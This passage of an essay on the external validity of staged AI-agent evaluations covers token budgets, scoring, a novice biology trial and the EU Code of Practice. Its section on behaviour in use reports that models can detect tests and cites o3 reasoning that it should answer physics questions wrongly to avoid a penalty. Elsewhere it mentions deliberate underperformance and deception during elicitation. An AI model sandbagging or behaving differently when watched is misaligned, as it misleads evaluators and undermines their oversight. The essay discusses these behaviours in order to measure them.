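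Suppose System B scores 87% and 57% after its own round of tuning on the development set, instead of 85% and 45%. The interaction shrinks from −0.56 to −0.25. At face value, more than half of System B's shortfall came from prompts written for another model, although with 100 tasks per cell neither interaction differs clearly from zero. A company that plans to install the new model without changing the harness should use the original scores, while an evaluator who wants to know what the new model could do should use the new ones.

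For comparisons over several years, evaluators would also have to retune the old system, because elicitation techniques improve. A team that applies this year's techniques only to this year's model will attribute gains from better elicitation to the model. Retuning System A with the new techniques, on the old development set, would show how much of the gain comes from the techniques.

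## Which conclusions a staged test supports

People usually run a staged test because they want to know how a system will do outside it. Suppose an agent that repairs software meets the pass mark on every stage, and its evaluators set those marks in advance. A company wants to conclude that the agent will also repair most of the faults its customers report next year. For that, five further premises have to hold:

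1. The stages vary the things that matter in use.
2. Results between the stages, and beyond them, follow the same pattern.
3. The scoring captures what the company means by success.
4. The agent behaves in use as it did in the test.
5. The agent that the company uses next year resembles the one that the evaluators tested.

If the company is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises are independent, it can be only about 59% sure that all five are true. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe a similar chain of inferences from score to capability, and then to usefulness and safe deployment. They read hundreds of agent logs, checked their findings against published evaluation reports, and found cases where each step failed.

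### Do the stages vary what matters?

Evaluators can only vary the features they think of. If every program in System A's four sets is small, passing the stages is no evidence about large programs.

Every stage may also share the same computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular gave agents far larger budgets than usual on their private cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates kept rising up to AISI's limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that capped every stage at 2 million tokens would miss all of those successes, even if its tasks varied widely.

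Evaluators don't have to think of every feature if they can sample tasks from real use. The company could add a stage of 50 fault reports drawn at random from last year's records. Features that nobody had listed would appear about as often as they do in practice. The sample could still miss rare features, since one that occurs in 2% of reports has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 50.

Misuse is harder to sample because there is no collection of typical AI-assisted attacks on, say, power grids. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers work with experts to write scenarios of how serious harm might occur, then build evaluations from them. This is a sensible substitute, but the stages again depend on which scenarios people thought of.

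### Between the stages and beyond them

System A solved 51% of Java faults with a failing test and 33% of Python concurrency faults without one. Nobody tested it on Java concurrency faults without a failing test. If the two difficulties add up in log-odds, it would solve about 21% of them. But System A may rely on a failing test to locate Java faults, in which case it would solve almost none. The evaluators can settle this with fairly little work by writing a few dozen such tasks.

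They may not be able to do the same for tasks far beyond the stages, such as repairs that take a person several months. The strongest argument for extrapolating to such tasks is that some patterns hold over a very wide range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the computing an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The pattern covers 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, although individual tasks vary a lot around it.

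A regular pattern is a reasonable basis for predicting results slightly beyond the tested range, but not far beyond it. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate the model would reach 100% after about 13 more doublings, so the pattern has to break at some point, and results up to 50 million tokens don't show where.

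The pattern also doesn't hold in some other fields. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

### Does the scoring capture success?

A code repair can pass every automated test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written repairs for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Most of the repairs had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed.

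Some of those rejections reflect inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. The approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below the automated scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI repairs as often as good human ones, which the study could not check.

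METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Some rejections were for style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which better prompts might fix. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may differ for current models. The result is strong evidence that passing a test doesn't mean a repair is finished, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent could finish the repair with some help.

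Evaluators who audit the passes in each stage should also check whether users would accept the work, because the acceptance rate may change between stages. For example, System A scores 66% in the same-family stage and 33% in the unseen stage. If reviewers accept 60% of its passes in the same-family stage and 40% in the unseen stage, its rates of usable repairs are about 40% and 13%. The share of success that carries over is then a third instead of a half.

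Scoring can also underestimate what agents can do. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects can reject correct solutions, because their writers wanted to check one specific change. Kirgis and colleagues found a larger effect on τ-Bench Airline, where agents deal with simulated airline customers. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often agents succeed on all five attempts.

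A pass or fail score also doesn't show how an agent reached its result. An agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same zero as one that fails after deleting a branch of the company's code. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can tell such cases apart only by reading the logs. The company should read the logs of successes too, since an agent may break a rule while reaching a correct answer.

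### Does the system behave in use as it did in the test?

Tests of AI models often leave out the person who will use the model. AI models do very well on biology benchmarks, sometimes better than experts, which has raised concern that they could help novices do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Both groups had eight weeks for tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

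Four of the 77 participants with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models' ability on benchmarks evidently did not produce a large gain for these users. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers on some tasks, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

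These figures are not good evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but there were only nine completions in total, so the trial had little statistical power. A post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks estimates that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also has a narrow scope. It measured help to people, so it provides little evidence about an agent that works alone. Its models dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is useful for judging how test results carry over to real use because it shows that a high benchmark score does not establish that a model is a useful tool for novices, which needs to be tested separately.

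A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In experiments, some models could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, though not perfectly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would lead to a penalty.

If a model changes its behaviour whenever it detects a test, its results can be perfectly consistent across all the stages and still be a poor guide to how it behaves in actual use. Adding stages doesn't solve this, because they are also tests that the model may detect.

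Evaluation awareness is a bigger threat to the claim that a system cannot or would not do something than to the claim that it can, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't show one it lacks without cheating. The company can also start with a limited release, review a random sample of the agent's work there, and compare the results with the forecast from the test. A model might recognise that kind of review too, but it would have far fewer clues.

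### Will later systems resemble the one tested?

The company will probably replace the agent's model within a year. A newer model is usually better on average, but AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. If the company relies on the agent for 20 kinds of repair, and the new model has an independent 10% chance of being worse at each, the chance that it is worse at one or more is 88%.

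AISI had not yet published the analysis behind those percentages, and some of the apparent losses may be luck. If two equally good models each solve a task half the time, and each gets five attempts, the newer one will score lower on about 38% of such tasks by chance. To find real losses, an evaluator needs more attempts on the tasks that matter most.

Newer models may also use a larger token budget differently from older ones. AISI limits one set of cyber evaluations to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. When it estimated the past year's progress with 50 million tokens, the trend was about 60% steeper. A fixed budget that was adequate for last year's system may therefore fail to measure a growing share of what this year's system can do.

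A staged test can't guarantee anything about a future system. Evaluators can treat a result as expired whenever the model, tools or budget changes, then use bridging runs to check whether the old conclusion still holds. Comparing old and new scores also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the tasks measure the same ability in both systems, so a new system with new tools may need new tasks.

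### Four claims and the evidence they need

How much these objections matter depends on what the evaluators want to claim. In the table, a result is sound if the tasks and scoring work, nobody has broken the freeze, and the result is too large to attribute to chance.

| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do X | A sound success on X | Repeated failure makes it doubtful but seldom refutes it |
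| The system cannot do X | Repeated failure despite strong elicitation | One sound success on X |
| The evaluation is valid for a stated range | Forecasts that hold on tasks sampled from that range | Sound forecast errors, within the range, that exceed the stated limit |
| The evaluation is valid in general | No finite number of passes is enough | One sound forecast error of that size, anywhere |

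A single success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes. The company needs to know how often, because an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has only a 33% chance of solving five in a row.

The test conditions also affect what a success shows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task. In one condition, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. Success in that condition shows what a model can do with a reliable check on its answers. An attacker has such a check, because they can see whether an attack got into the network, but a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis usually doesn't.

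Repeated failure in a staged test does not prove that a system cannot do a task. If a system fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Even a 1% chance per attempt gives someone who tries 100 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Weak elicitation is usually a bigger problem than a small number of attempts. If a model's score is still rising when the test ends, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to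 100 million, with no sign of levelling off.

A staged test is particularly weak evidence that a system cannot do a task, because the evaluators freeze the system before running it on the unseen stage. Someone who wanted to use System A on concurrency faults would tune it for them. After the frozen run, the evaluators should therefore elicit again on part of the unseen stage, test the result on the rest, and report both scores.

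Strong elicitation in that second round means fixing spurious failures, trying suitable tools and raising the budget until the score levels off. It also means checking whether low scores come from refusals or deliberate underperformance, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Even then, a claim that the system "cannot" do a task should describe the effort made, such as "three engineers could not get the system to do this in two weeks with 100 million tokens per attempt".

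Developers sometimes argue indirectly that a model cannot help a novice carry out an attack, using what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. If the attack requires a certain skill and the model can't supply it, then the model can't remove that obstacle for the novice. This takes fewer resources than simulating the whole attack, but it also assumes that there is no way around the missing skill.

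**A staged test can support the claim that forecasts hold across a stated range of tasks.** Suppose evaluators claim their forecasts will be within 10 points for any family of Python repair tasks of up to 500 lines. If they draw 20 such families at random and the forecasts hold for all of them, they can be 95% confident that the forecasts would fail for no more than about 14% of families in the range. The result is no evidence about families outside the range, and testing another 200 families from within it would not change that.

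*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers who run trials of whether AI helps people to specify the population, task, organisation and AI setup to which a finding applies, and what further evidence would extend it. Staged tests need the same statement, because readers can rarely reconstruct it from published scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the results.

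Suppose the evaluators claim that their evaluation is valid in general, meaning that a development score predicts the score on any other software work to within 10 points. System A scored 72% on the development set and 33% on the unseen stage. The difference is 39 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points if results within families are correlated as before. Even the low end of that range, about 18 points, exceeds 10, so the claim is false. It doesn't matter whether the score fell because of harder tasks, overfitting or a missing skill, because the claim covered all software work.

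A failure on the unseen stage refutes the general claim only if the result is sound. If that stage contains 20 broken tasks, as in the earlier audit example, removing them leaves a difference of 31 points with a margin of error of about 22. The true difference could then be under 10 points, so the general claim is no longer clearly refuted. If System A had scored 70% on the unseen stage, this one test would not have refuted the claim, but many kinds of software work would still be untested.

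### More varied tasks or a theory of capability

Researchers disagree about how to better use results on tested tasks to predict performance on new ones. Some want broader samples of tasks. Others argue that no sample is informative without a theory of what the scores measure.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make the case for breadth. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks and f_M(t) the performance of model M on task t. They define the model's generality as

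E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

which is its average performance on tasks drawn from Q. The definition doesn't assume that a fixed list of tasks stays representative, or that a hidden trait such as intelligence explains the scores. This is a strong position when evaluators can sample from Q. A company with a year of fault reports can draw some at random, run the agent and calculate a margin of error. Any theory of repair skill would only add assumptions that could be wrong.

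Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who each build a robot to play sports. The first optimises for handball, badminton and polo together. The second optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quality fits all three sports. The first approach works best, but it had already included polo. The example therefore shows the benefit of including a task in the sample, but doesn't show how the first robot would do at a fourth sport.

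Jo and Wilson's *Position* argues for theory. In one kind of model it describes, each task requires certain skills, and the evaluator must decide how the skills combine. Suppose System A has mastered Java but not concurrency, and that it solves 90% of tasks when it has the skills it needs and 5% of other tasks by guessing. Its chance of fixing a concurrency fault in a Java program is then 5% if the task requires both skills, or 90% if either is enough. Tasks that involve only one skill can't show which rule is correct, however many the evaluators collect. Any forecast for the combined task depends on one of these rules, so it is better to state which.

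Jo and Wilson also show that the choice of theory affects the interpretation of real results. They analysed seven open-source language models on eight tasks under four theories. One theory gave much higher estimates of social reasoning than another from the same answers, because under it a lack of world knowledge could explain some of the failures instead. They don't say which theory is correct, and recommend checking whether a conclusion holds under several theories.

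The main weakness of the theoretical approach is that several theories may fit the data, so an evaluator can pick a convenient one and present a guess as a measurement. Some people therefore argue that benchmarks should just predict real outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret the scores. Jo and Wilson agree that interpretation shouldn't replace prediction, but argue that an explicit theory makes clear what the evaluators are predicting.

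The argument for breadth is better when evaluators can sample the uses they care about, because a theory can't make up for ignoring available evidence. When they can't, as with rare attacks or next year's products, they have to extrapolate, which requires some theory. Dhar and colleagues come close to making this point themselves. They point out that two models with the same average score may differ greatly if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so evaluators should track how success falls as difficulty rises. Tracking this requires a judgment about what makes a task difficult.

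Staged tests can help assess theories as well as breadth. Evaluators can write down what each theory predicts for Java concurrency faults and then test the model on 50 of them. A score of 8% would be strong evidence against the rule that either skill is enough. ADeLe's forecasts for new benchmarks are a partial success of this kind, although their accuracy did not show that its list of abilities was right.

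### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a formal commitment that addresses part of this problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) released that July, applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The chapter calls for rigorous model evaluations, which includes external validity, meaning that the results should be a usable proxy for how the model behaves outside the evaluation environment.

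The code does not prescribe staged tests, but they can provide some of the evidence. The list of features that differ between stages shows which differences from real use the developer has examined. The forecast errors on later stages show how good a proxy the earlier results were. A developer who reports that forecasts were within 8 points on related tasks and 25 points off on unseen ones gives a regulator much more useful evidence than a general assurance of validity would.

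According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects others to use it. A frozen run alone can't meet these requirements, so the developer also needs the second round of elicitation on the later tasks.

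The chapter's commitments are about models, but a staged test always scores a whole system, including the harness the model runs in. If a developer runs every stage in its own harness, it has evidence about the model only in that harness, and customers will use the model in many others. Running the later stages in two or three harnesses would show whether the forecasts depend on the developer's software.
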